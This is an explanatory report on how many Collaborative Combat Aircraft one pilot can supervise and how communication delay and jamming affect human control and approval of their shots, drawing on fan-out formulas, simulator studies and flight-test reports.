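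No CCA has fought in a war. The published accounts of mock combat describe orders that aircraft obeyed and shots that people approved, but none describes a pilot refusing a shot, calling off an attack halfway through or taking a CCA back from another supervisor who had given it a bad order. The human's authority matters most in those situations, and a test team could stage any of them with simulated missiles. Jensen wants CCAs in large exercises such as Red Flag as soon as possible. Pilots there fly against a practised mock enemy that also jams their radios, so a refused request or a late recall is likely to happen without being planned.

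## How many aircraft can one pilot supervise?

The US Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs it expects one pilot to control. Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. In the public flight tests, fighter pilots have each controlled about one. Researchers have studied the question for more than twenty years, mostly with robots and small drones, and their answers range from about two vehicles to about a hundred. The answers vary mostly with how often a vehicle needs its supervisor's attention and what else the supervisor has to do.

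### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively the fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then takes to work out what the vehicle needs and instruct it.

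fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a CCA can patrol for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the pilot takes 20 seconds to look at it, decide and give the instruction. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or 4, because the pilot can spend 20 seconds on each of three other aircraft while the first one patrols.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so its neglect time is shorter where the obstacles are closer together. A CCA could similarly go a long time without help over empty sea, but only a very short time among enemy fighters and missile batteries. Its fan-out therefore isn't fixed, and will probably be lowest in the heaviest fighting.

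A longer neglect time doesn't always help, either. A robot that drives more slowly can go longer between instructions, but it also takes longer to arrive. A more capable machine may need more elaborate instructions. If a CCA could work alone for 120 seconds but took 60 seconds to brief, its fan-out would be 3, compared with 4 for the simpler aircraft.

The two quantities also depend on the person. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before a robot was in trouble, sometimes because they could see a dead end ahead and sometimes, they suspected, because they didn't trust it. Interaction also takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. An engineer who uses the interaction time measured with one aircraft in the formula will therefore overestimate how many aircraft a pilot can supervise.

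### Aircraft that have to wait

The formula works only if a vehicle gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It waits during the interaction itself, while the operator thinks. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which they attributed to a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Interaction time already includes the thinking, so the revised formula adds only the queue and the slow recognition:

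fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 4 to 60 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1, or 2.5. Waiting reduces capacity because an aircraft in a queue performs below standard the whole time, even though it takes up none of the pilot's time. Without that penalty, a pilot could be credited with supervising any number of aircraft while ignoring most of them.

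Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. The drones followed planned routes on their own. The operator changed the plans when targets or threats changed and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Three people used each of four scheduling aids: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline that flagged busy periods and suggested changes, and a timeline combined with management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto arming or firing.

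In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, which ran several times faster than real time, the average wait in a queue was 35 seconds and the average interaction took 82 seconds. When an operator failed to notice a problem, the average delay was 264 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell counted this delay only when the operator wasn't doing anything else, so the operator had time to help the drone but hadn't realised it needed help. These lapses accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

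Including the delays reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. Cuts of that size would reduce the four CCAs in the example to between 2.6 and 1.3. The cut was smallest under management by exception, but even operators who no longer had to fire the weapons overlooked drones in trouble. Operators who had the timeline with suggestions struggled most. They became absorbed in tidying the schedule, where fixing one conflict sometimes created another, and lost track of the drones.

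Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying them to other tasks. They intended the formula to give an upper limit, not to predict what a person will manage. It doesn't measure whether the vehicles do the right thing, which is important when they carry weapons. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) found that operators using management by exception did best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets.

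### A pilot with a fighter to fly

Even the revised formula allows no time for tasks other than supervision. In the original example, four aircraft at 20 seconds each take up the whole 80-second cycle, so the pilot has no time left to look out of the window.

People can't keep that up. In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles to new targets in flight. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness dropped significantly at 16. One person could handle so many because a missile already in flight needs little attention unless its target changes. More usefully for CCAs, people did significantly worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. That limit reduces the four aircraft in the example to 2.8, before accounting for any waiting.

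A fighter pilot has less time than that for supervision. Suppose that flying the jet, working its radar and talking on the radio take half of the pilot's time. Under the 70% limit, only a fifth is left for CCAs, or 16 seconds in every 80, which isn't enough for one aircraft that needs 20. The one-half figure is invented, and a real pilot's workload varies constantly, but the calculation shows why results from people at desks can't be applied directly to pilots in a cockpit.

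In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) measured how supervising drones affects a pilot's formation flying. (This McMullen is Eric McMullen, a naval officer, not the test leader at Eglin.) They had 34 military fighter aviators fly close formation in F-18 simulators for five-minute periods. The aviators flew with no other task, then while using a targeting camera and while supervising drones from a tablet mounted on the left side of the cockpit. Supervising the drones included sending reconnaissance aircraft to several sites, judging from their pictures whether each site held a threat, and assigning other drones to attack.

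Both extra tasks made the aviators drop further back from the aircraft they were following and hold their distance less steadily. The drone task was significantly harder than the camera task. McMullen and Grass found no evidence that aviators with more flight hours coped better, so experience may not help much. Close formation needs constant small corrections, and a sensible pilot would try not to direct drones while flying it, so the experiment probably overstates how much directing them would interfere with flying on a quiet patrol. But a pilot dodging a missile would have even less attention to spare, and can't choose when that happens.

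Timing is a further problem, because the formula gives its best result when the aircraft need help one after another. If all four in the example need help at once, the last one waits 60 seconds. In combat, aircraft often need help at the same time because the same event affects several of them, such as an enemy formation coming within range or a missile battery switching on its radar.

People struggle to follow simultaneous events even outside combat. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of search missions with on-screen explanations of why drones had changed course or slowed down. The students were taking a class on drone software, but 83% of them couldn't understand or check all the events that happened together. The researchers then redesigned the display so that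 a full explanation appeared only when a drone had low confidence in its decision. This reduces clutter, but wrong decisions made with high confidence get less scrutiny. One of the recordings showed a drone following a ball that it had mistaken for a person.

### From two drones to a hundred

More automation doesn't reliably let a person handle more aircraft. In an experiment published in 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people look for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The participants worked under manual control, management by consent (the software acts only if the operator approves) and management by exception (the software acts unless the operator objects). The software's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either of the other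 modes. Management by exception should demand less of the operator's attention than management by consent, so saving attention can't be all that matters.

The largest numbers of aircraft per pilot come from parcel delivery. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervised 25 to 30 simulated drones in one session and 80 to 100 in another. Each session lasted an hour and included encounters with crewed aircraft and a change in the weather. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, speech and other signals. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

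Adams and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that they had debunked the idea that more drones mean worse performance. The eye-tracking data for the larger fleet came from six pilots, and a difference can easily go undetected in so small a group. Wing was also a partner in the research and would benefit if regulators let each pilot supervise more drones.

Still, Wing's operation shows that the number of vehicles alone can be a poor measure of a pilot's workload. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events themselves. The pilots spent most of their time watching a display of nearby crewed aircraft, which takes about as long for 100 drones as for 30 in the same airspace. When the weather turned bad, the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation, which is one decision for any number of drones. CCAs would be far easier to supervise in large numbers if their pilots had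 jobs like these. But CCAs, unlike parcel drones, may come under fire and request permission to kill people.

People can supervise far fewer drones when they have to follow each one. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a miniature three-dimensional map in a headset. The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones. With more, they mostly stopped following the fleet and responded to alerts instead. That is a reasonable way to inspect buildings, provided the drones can detect their own problems.

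The limit may be even lower when pilots need to know where everything is. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots used a touchscreen map to give tasks to drones, starting with one drone and building up to seven. They were occasionally instructed to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it. The typical time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 seconds with three.

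Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, and concluded that their capacity was much lower. The data only weakly support that conclusion, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the time with four drones was back down to 0.54 seconds. However, the results became more scattered as the number of drones increased, so pilots may have known exactly where some drones were and had to search for others. The pilots weren't flying the helicopter at the time, so the result is a bit more worrying for anyone who also has to fly.

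A US Air Force experiment came closer to the job of a CCA pilot. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot monitored four CCAs, reported any odd behaviour and picked one CCA to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one of the aircraft was unreliable. The pilots reported significantly more workload from the unreliable aircraft than from the reliable ones, so a ratio that works with four working aircraft may not work when one of them has a fault or battle damage.

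### Three to one or eight to one?

Lockheed Martin, which proposed the higher ratio, makes the F-35 and has an interest in showing that the fighter can command many drones. A cockpit computer may well be able to send orders to eight aircraft, but that doesn't mean the pilot can supervise them. The fan-out formula shows roughly what supervising eight would require.

The table uses the same 20-second interaction as before and leaves out all waiting time. The middle column is for a supervisor with no other work, and the right-hand column is for a fighter pilot who can spare a fifth of their time for supervision.

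| CCAs per pilot | Neglect time needed, no other work | Neglect time needed, a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 min 20 s |
| 3 | 40 s | 4 min 40 s |
| 5 | 1 min 20 s | 8 min |
| 8 | 2 min 20 s | 13 min |

A CCA that circles with its radar on or flies ahead as a decoy can easily go thirteen minutes without help, but this is much harder in a fight, where it may need permission to shoot a minute after its last order. A ratio of 8:1 therefore looks plausible for aircraft that mostly carry sensors or jammers, but doubtful for eight aircraft that are all hunting enemy fighters and each need approval to fire. Even 3:1 requires CCAs that can go nearly five minutes without help, unless the pilot is less busy at that moment.

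If each intercept requires three decisions from the pilot, as in the play that reserves the shot for the pilot, three CCAs making one attack each require nine decisions, and eight CCAs require 24. If all eight request approval to fire at once and the pilot takes five seconds over each request, the last aircraft waits 35 seconds before the pilot considers its request. Two jets flying towards each other at a combined 600 metres per second get 21 kilometres closer in that time. With three CCAs, the longest wait is 10 seconds, in which the jets get 6 kilometres closer.

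Anyone who proposes a ratio should also state which decisions the pilot keeps. An air force could reach 8:1 by building CCAs that need less help, which is what most people have in mind, or by no longer requiring the pilot to approve each shot. Both would be reported as 8:1. Sharing the CCAs among more people, for example with an operator in a radar aircraft, would avoid that choice but lower the ratio.

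Lt. Gen. Cropsey's warning about "drowning" people in data suggests that the Air Force knows it hasn't solved this problem. Trevithick reports that Cropsey, speaking of military work in general before turning to CCAs, described a "massive cognitive load" that already overwhelms operators. Cropsey wants choosing where to point and what to shoot to be largely intuitive, and he compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He also wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators before it risks people in the air.

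The phone is a good model for the controls but a less helpful one for the decision to shoot, which can remain difficult however simple the button is. A screen that shows a doubtful radar contact as a clean red symbol makes the pilot's choice feel easy by hiding the doubt. Cropsey's remarks are better read as a senior buyer's admission that the aircraft are further along than the means of supervising them. They don't measure a pilot's workload with any particular number of CCAs.

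### Tablets, voice and grouped orders

A better cockpit interface mainly shortens the interaction time. If the pilot in the example could give an order in 10 seconds instead of 20, the formula's result would rise from 4 aircraft to 7. This large theoretical gain explains much of the interest in alternatives to the tablet. A tablet can show a map and let the pilot point at things, but the pilot has to look down at it and spare a hand.

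Spoken orders leave the pilot's hands and eyes free. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, estimated that one spoken order might replace more than twenty manual actions. The advantage shrinks if the software misinterprets the order. "Send the left one round behind them" is clear to a human wingman who sees the same picture, but a computer may have to ask which one and behind whom. Saget and colleagues proposed that the interface ask the operator more questions in quiet periods and resolve more ambiguities itself in busy ones. This protects the pilot's attention, but it also means that the software does most of its guessing during combat.

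No single method of giving drones orders seems to be best throughout a mission. Dudek's dissertation on commanding drones from a fighter cockpit, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), reports four simulator studies with German Air Force fighter pilots. The pilots gave orders by tapping a touchscreen, drawing gestures on it, speaking, and looking at an object while pressing a button. How well each method worked depended heavily on the situation, so Dudek recommends giving pilots a choice of methods.

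Dudek also compared software that proposes an order for the pilot to accept with software that points out problems in an order the pilot has composed. The second approach can make pilots better at noticing the system's errors, but it takes longer. An air force that judged interfaces only by speed or fan-out would choose software that proposes orders, and its pilots might miss more errors.

The largest savings come from giving one order to several aircraft. If a pilot could treat eight CCAs as two groups of four, the neglect time needed in the right-hand column of the table would fall from 13 minutes to 3. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) tested this with German Air Force pilots in a jet simulator. A pilot could give a task to a single aircraft or to a whole team, and planning software in the pilot's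 own jet divided team tasks among the aircraft. Team orders were faster and less prone to error, but in some situations the pilots needed to direct an individual aircraft in the team.

Heilemann and colleagues had good reason to keep that option. In earlier experiments at their institute, pilots were less aware of the situation and less able to control it when up to five uncrewed aircraft divided a complex task by negotiating among themselves. Very large groups may not allow individual control at all. Heilemann and colleagues cite research in which a swarm performed much worse when people intervened directly in its workings. They therefore proposed a software go-between that takes one order for the whole swarm. A pilot who commands a swarm this way has one thing to supervise, but can't easily pull out a member that is heading for the wrong target.

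This work has stayed close to the lower end of the proposed ratios. Heilemann and colleagues describe teams of three to five uncrewed vehicles with one command aircraft. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* describes a later series of trials in which each pilot had up to three uncrewed combat aircraft and one swarm. The pilots spent about a day and a half learning the cockpit functions, then flew five full missions, some against strong air defences. An 8:1 ratio with separately commanded aircraft would go beyond anything in these experiments.

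Grouping also does little to help a pilot switch attention from one aircraft to another. Before giving an order, the pilot has to recall where the second CCA is, what it was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell called this cognitive reorientation and couldn't measure it separately from the rest of the interaction, because a mouse click shows when someone selects a drone but not when they have understood its situation. Shillig and colleagues found some evidence of it using an eye tracker. When pilots weren't sure where a drone was, they tended to look first at the one they had dealt with most recently.

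## What does communication delay do to human control?

Even when the radios work well, orders take time to reach the aircraft, and the pilot's picture of it is slightly out of date. The fan-out formula does not account for either delay. Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival or effect. A latency of half a second can make an aircraft hard to steer, but people can still supervise some machines with a delay of ten seconds.

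### Where the time goes

Suppose a CCA detects a hostile fighter and requests permission to fire. Its radar takes time to measure the fighter's position, and its computer takes time to turn the measurements into a track. Software then compresses and encrypts the message, and the radio may have to wait for its turn to transmit. A relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, adds distance and some processing. The cockpit computer decrypts the message and draws it on the screen. The pilot has to notice the request, understand it and decide. The answer then makes the same trip in reverse, and the CCA has to act on it.

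Engineers can speed up most of these steps, but not the radio signal, which travels at the speed of light. A geostationary satellite stays 35,786 kilometres above one point on the equator, so a signal that goes straight up and back down covers 71,572 kilometres.

71,572 km ÷ 299,792 km per second = 0.24 seconds

A command sent through a geostationary satellite and the response to it take 0.48 seconds in total, or slightly longer for stations that aren't directly below the satellite. A direct radio signal from an F-22 to a CCA 60 kilometres away takes 0.0002 seconds one way, so nearly all the delay on such a link comes from the equipment. A satellite 500 kilometres up adds about 0.003 seconds one way, plus the time for any hops between satellites. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports that low-orbit control significantly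 reduced latency in early tests with a Reaper.

Actual delays are longer than the signal's travel time. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a range of delays for aircraft flown from beyond the horizon. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) give estimates of the delay in remote pilots' voice messages to air traffic control. *Predictive Feedback Augmentation for Manual Control of a UAV with Latency* (Cox and Wong, 2018) gives figures for hobby drones flown over short distances.

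| Connection | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio command | about 0.03 s | Cox and Wong |
| Local video link | 0.04 s to several tenths of a second | Cox and Wong |
| Geostationary satellite, travel time only | 0.24 s one way | calculated above |
| Remote control beyond the horizon | 0.25 to 1.0 s one way | Thirtyacre |
| Voice through a ground network | 0.4 s one way | Hayashi and colleagues |
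| Voice through a satellite | 0.9 s one way, or 2.0 s on a long route | Hayashi and colleagues |

These figures cover different equipment and different parts of the chain, so they show the general size of the delays but don't support an exact ranking. Delays also vary from one minute to the next. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), who study remotely driven cars, list location, network congestion and weather among the causes, and add that human reaction time differs between operators and situations.

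### Why delay makes steering unstable

A pilot steers by making a correction, seeing the result and making another. If the nose is too low, the pilot pulls the stick back. With a delay of half a second, nothing happens on the screen at first, so the pilot keeps pulling. By the time the nose reaches the right height on the screen, the real nose is already too high. The pilot then pushes forward, again for too long, and the aircraft swings the other way.

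*Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation* (Thurling, 2000) describes this effect as a phase lag, which is the delay expressed in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full swing up and down.

phase lag = 360 × swings per second × delay in seconds

A delay of 0.5 seconds makes the pilot's corrections lag by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) if they go up and down once every two seconds, and by half a cycle (180 degrees) if they go up and down once a second. With a lag of half a cycle, each correction arrives when the aircraft needs the opposite one, and the aircraft's swings grow if the corrections are strong enough.

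The pilot can restore stability by correcting more gently, but then follows the target less closely. Correcting gently is also counterinstinctive. Thurling quotes an earlier NASA study with an F-8 fighter, which found that if a pilot gets no immediate response, "his gains skyrocket", meaning he uses the stick more forcefully.

In *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*, Milliman describes how the US Navy tested how much delay people could handle before losing control, letting them crash hundreds of simulated Pioneer and Predator drones. An F/A-18 fighter responds to the pilot aboard in under a tenth of a second.

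In Thirtyacre's experiment, which was closer to air combat, 29 fighter pilots flew 348 simulated dogfights with round-trip delays between zero and 1.25 seconds. A score of 1 meant that the pilot ended up directly behind the enemy and pointing at it, and a score of -1 meant the reverse. A delay of 0.25 seconds had no significant effect, and pilots often failed to notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

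The minimum delay through a geostationary satellite is about twice the delay that pilots could safely ignore. Half a second made no significant difference in the high-speed fights, where pilots could hold a long, steady turn and make fewer corrections. But Thirtyacre's range for real links corresponds to a round trip of 0.5 to 2 seconds, and pilots lost control at the longer delays in that range. The simulated jet could also out-turn its opponent, so pilots often stayed ahead despite the delay, and the drop in their scores is a better measure of its effect than the scores themselves.

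Changes in delay also impair control. Thurling had six pilots fly a small NASA drone and found that they adapted to whatever delay they had just experienced. After a long delay, they flew poorly with a short one that they had previously handled adequately. Thurling had to change the test procedure to reset their habits between runs. An enemy who made a datalink's delay vary could therefore impair manual control more than one would expect from the average delay.

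### Moving and waiting

People who can't steer continuously can still work in steps. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how long people took to complete a simple task with a remote mechanical hand that copied their movements after a delay. The researchers could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long a person would take with one.

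*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement, stopped until they could see the result, then made the next one. The extra time was proportional to the number of stops, which is why the prediction worked.

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and requires the operator to check the result five times would take about 20 seconds with a two-second delay. The operator's movements stay accurate, but the delay slows the task, especially the parts that need precision.

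An operator can move a mechanical hand and wait to see the result because the hand stays put, but a jet flying at 300 metres per second travels 600 metres in two seconds, and its opponent moves too. Thirtyacre saw dogfight pilots try something similar to moving and waiting. They repeated a manoeuvre until the aircraft did what they wanted, and only occasionally went back to observing the enemy.

The formula also suggests a better solution, which is to give the machine bigger tasks so that the operator waits less often. Cox and Wong credit Ferrell and Sheridan with setting this out in 1967, so supervisory control developed partly as a remedy for delay, long before anyone wanted one pilot to control several jets.

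### Predictive displays

Another remedy is to show the pilot a prediction of the aircraft's state. A computer at the control station can start from the last report it received and add the expected effects of the commands the pilot has sent, using an approximate model of how the aircraft responds.

predicted attitude = last reported attitude + expected change from commands sent since then

The display responds as soon as the pilot moves the stick by predicting the aircraft's motion. Cox and Wong borrowed this method from online video games, which move a player's character immediately and correct its position when the server replies. In a test on recorded flights of a quadcopter 112 millimetres across, the typical error in predicted roll was about one degree for a one-second delay. Each prediction starts from the aircraft's latest report, so errors build up only over the length of the delay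 rather than the whole flight.

Thurling tested a predictive display with pilots in real flight tests. A bar on the drone's camera picture marked where the nose would point once the latest commands took effect. Without prediction, pilots reached the limit at 189 milliseconds of added delay, when half reported a serious tendency to oscillate. With prediction, five of six still rated the handling as adequate at 389 milliseconds.

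The total delay that pilots could tolerate rose by about half, from 372 to 572 milliseconds. Thurling describes this as a doubling, which leaves out the roughly 183 milliseconds of delay already in the control system. The real limit could be higher, because Thurling stopped at 389 milliseconds of added delay, when a filter in the display began to interfere.

The pilots' workload fell, but they didn't follow the target any more accurately. They were good at keeping the predicted bar on the target, but the aircraft often wasn't where the bar showed it. The computer's predictions didn't account for gusts that pushed the aircraft off course, and small stick movements sometimes had less effect than predicted. Thurling later improved the predictor enough to restore accuracy in simulation.

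Cox and Wong's equations show why gusts are such a problem. Prediction lets pilots see the expected effect of their own commands without delay. But if something else disturbs the aircraft, data about the disturbance still has to travel down the link, and the correction still has to travel back up. An enemy's turn causes the same problem. A predictive display can show a pilot where the CCA will probably be in one second, but its estimate of where the enemy will be is much less reliable.

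### Fast loops aboard, old information in the cockpit

A CCA's autopilot corrects for a gust within a fraction of a second, without sending anything to the pilot. An order to "patrol this box" usually still makes sense a second later.

Automatic landing spares pilots from steering with a delayed signal, which still takes at least a quarter of a second to arrive by satellite. Thurling noted in 2000 that nobody had attempted to land a Predator through a satellite link with several hundred milliseconds of delay. By 2018, its larger relative the MQ-9B could take off and land automatically over such a link, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B*. The US Air Force has since practised satellite launch and recovery with Reapers to avoid sending a separate crew to the runway, as Defense Mirror's *MQ-9s Demo SATCOM Launch & Recovery in U.S.A.F.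 Exercise* describes.

Delay still affects decisions about fast-changing situations, most clearly the decision to shoot at another aircraft. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a CCA requests permission to fire while it and its target approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second. Each message takes 0.5 seconds, and the pilot takes 5 seconds to decide.

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
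|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the pilot | 0.5 s | 0.3 km |
| The pilot decides | 5 s | 3.0 km |
| The approval reaches the CCA | 0.5 s | 0.3 km |
| Total | 6 s | 3.6 km |

The human decision takes five of the six seconds. A link with no delay would save only 0.6 kilometres, and a pilot who decided one second faster would save just as much. An air force that wants quicker approvals should therefore try to speed up the pilot's decision before trying to speed up the satellite link. But the pilot may need those five seconds to notice that the contact is an airliner.

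The link delay matters more if the pilot needs to ask questions, because each request for a fresh radar picture adds another round trip, as each look did for Ferrell's operators. If the delay grows to 10 seconds each way, the same approval takes 25 seconds, and the aircraft get 15 kilometres closer in that time.

An approval or a veto can be out of date when it arrives, because the target can move and turn during the delay. In six seconds, a fighter travelling at 300 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres, and in a hard 7 g turn it can change direction by more than 70 degrees.

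### When it pays to wait

Waiting can help when a person supervises machines that coordinate with each other. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide a swarm of 40 simulated ground robots towards hidden targets. Participants could give the whole swarm a direction, stop it, or order the robots to keep a suitable distance from each other. Each person did the task without delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

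| Condition | Average targets found, out of 40 | Average heading orders given |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 |
| Delay of 10 seconds each way | 16.71 | 17.76 |
| Same delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 18.86 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found. With the predictive display, the number found was no longer significantly different from the number found without delay, although an experiment with 21 people could easily miss a small difference. A person at a control stick could not have coped with a 20-second round-trip delay, but the swarm's supervisors still found most of the targets they would have found without it.

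The swarm also stayed better connected with the delay than without it, because operators who had to wait gave fewer orders. Each time a new order arrived, the robots interpreted the direction slightly wrongly, then gradually corrected themselves by averaging their headings with those of their neighbours. Fewer orders gave them more time to settle. Walker and colleagues called this neglect benevolence, meaning that a swarm can benefit if its operator leaves it alone for a while.

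*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later formally defined the idea and raised the question of how to calculate the best time for the next command. According to *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, the operator has to know what the swarm is doing and predict how it will respond to an order. Communication delay makes both harder.

A pilot who changes the order every few seconds while four CCAs are still dividing up a task may keep making them start over. A cockpit display could show that the aircraft haven't finished, so the pilot knows to wait. This lesson from Walker's experiment is fairly narrow, because the targets didn't move or shoot. Even then, people found fewer targets with the delay, although the swarm was better connected.

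### Keeping approvals up to date

The simplest remedy is to show the pilot how old each piece of information is. The display might label a symbol "8 s", or draw a circle around it that grows as the report ages. A contact that can fly 300 metres per second could be anywhere within 2.4 kilometres of an eight-second-old position. The age should be counted from when the radar measured the contact, not from when the message arrived. Otherwise, a report that spent seven seconds in a queue will look new.

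A cockpit computer could also move the symbol to the contact's predicted current position. This is often more useful than showing an old position, but the prediction can mislead pilots. Those in Thurling's study accurately followed a predicted bar while the real aircraft was elsewhere. The display should distinguish measured positions from predicted ones, although the extra markings will add to an already crowded screen.

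Approvals to fire can expire too. If an approval is valid for 10 seconds from the radar measurement and reaches the CCA 6 seconds after that measurement, the CCA has 4 seconds left to fire. If the 10 seconds started when the approval arrived, an approval delayed by a minute would still be valid on arrival. Starting the count at the measurement is safer, but it requires the CCA and the cockpit to have synchronized clocks.

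A short expiry keeps the CCA from acting on an old decision but means more requests. If the CCA misses its 4-second window, it has to ask again, and the exchange uses up another 3.6 kilometres. A long expiry means fewer requests for the pilot but lets the CCA apply a decision to situations the pilot never saw. No fixed expiry suits every target, because a decision that still holds after ten seconds for a radar station on a hill may be out of date for a fighter that can turn at any moment.

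Expiry also doesn't help a pilot who changes their mind. If the pilot approves a shot and cancels it one second later, the cancellation will reach the CCA one second after the approval, when the missile may already have left. The CCA could wait two seconds before firing in case a cancellation follows, but at 600 metres per second the wait would use up 1.2 kilometres every time.

The most useful safeguard is probably a final check on board the CCA. The pilot's approval would come with conditions, which the CCA would test immediately before launch: it is still tracking the same contact, the contact is still inside the agreed area, and no friendly aircraft or airliner has come near the line of fire. If any condition isn't met, the CCA would hold fire and ask the pilot again. These checks don't depend on the link, so they work equally well with a delay of half a second or half a minute.

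Onboard checks depend on the CCA's sensors and software. If the aircraft has misidentified an airliner as a bomber, checking that it is still tracking the same contact won't reveal the mistake. The aircraft also can't check a condition that nobody wrote down. A pilot might approve a shot because the contact is heading for a friendly tanker, and the CCA would have no way to detect that this reason no longer applied once the tanker turned for home. Onboard checks therefore work best when the approval also expires, because expiry returns the decision to a person even when the aircraft has detected nothing wrong.

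### What the CCA tests reveal about delay

In tests, the F-22 and the F-35 sent orders to the MQ-20 over different kinds of link. The F-22 sent them directly by tactical datalink, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026). The F-35 used a low-orbit satellite link that European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes as "proliferated", meaning that it uses many satellites. Airforce Technology reports that the F-35 test lasted 3.5 hours and that the pilot issued commands "in real time".

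An earlier test was more relevant to the problem of late approval. The Aviationist (2025) reported that on 8 July 2025, an MQ-20 commanded from beyond the horizon carried out a simulated air-to-air engagement using information from nearby and distant sensors. The scenario mixed real and simulated aircraft. Information from distant sensors travels further and passes through more computers, so it would have been especially interesting to know how old it was.

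None of these accounts appears to give a measured delay, and "in real time" could mean a twentieth of a second or two seconds. Even an average delay wouldn't be enough, because a CCA link could be fast on average and still fail in the middle of a request to fire. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025), which simulates a remotely piloted high-performance aircraft flying between waypoints, combines three properties of a link: how long an exchange takes, how often the link is available, and whether it stays available until the exchange is complete.

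There are no public results on how long fighter pilots take to approve a CCA's shot, how old their information is when they approve it, or how often the situation changes before the approval arrives. Test teams could measure all of this without an enemy or a live missile. They could add artificial delay to a working link, as Thurling did, vary it without telling the pilot, and count how many approvals reach the aircraft after the target has turned away.

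## What happens when the link is jammed or lost?

Unlike a delayed order, a jammed order may never reach the aircraft, and the pilot may not find out whether it did. Engineers call it a lost link when the aircraft and supervisor can no longer exchange messages. The aircraft then follows instructions it received earlier, so the pilot's influence depends on how well those instructions fit what happens next.

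### Power and distance

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in interference so that the receiver can't read it. Two transmitters compete at one receiver, and the nearer one has a large advantage. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance the same power covers four times the area and the receiver collects a quarter as much. For simple antennas with a clear view of each other, this gives:

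jammer-to-signal ratio = (jammer's power ÷ controller's power) × (controller's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

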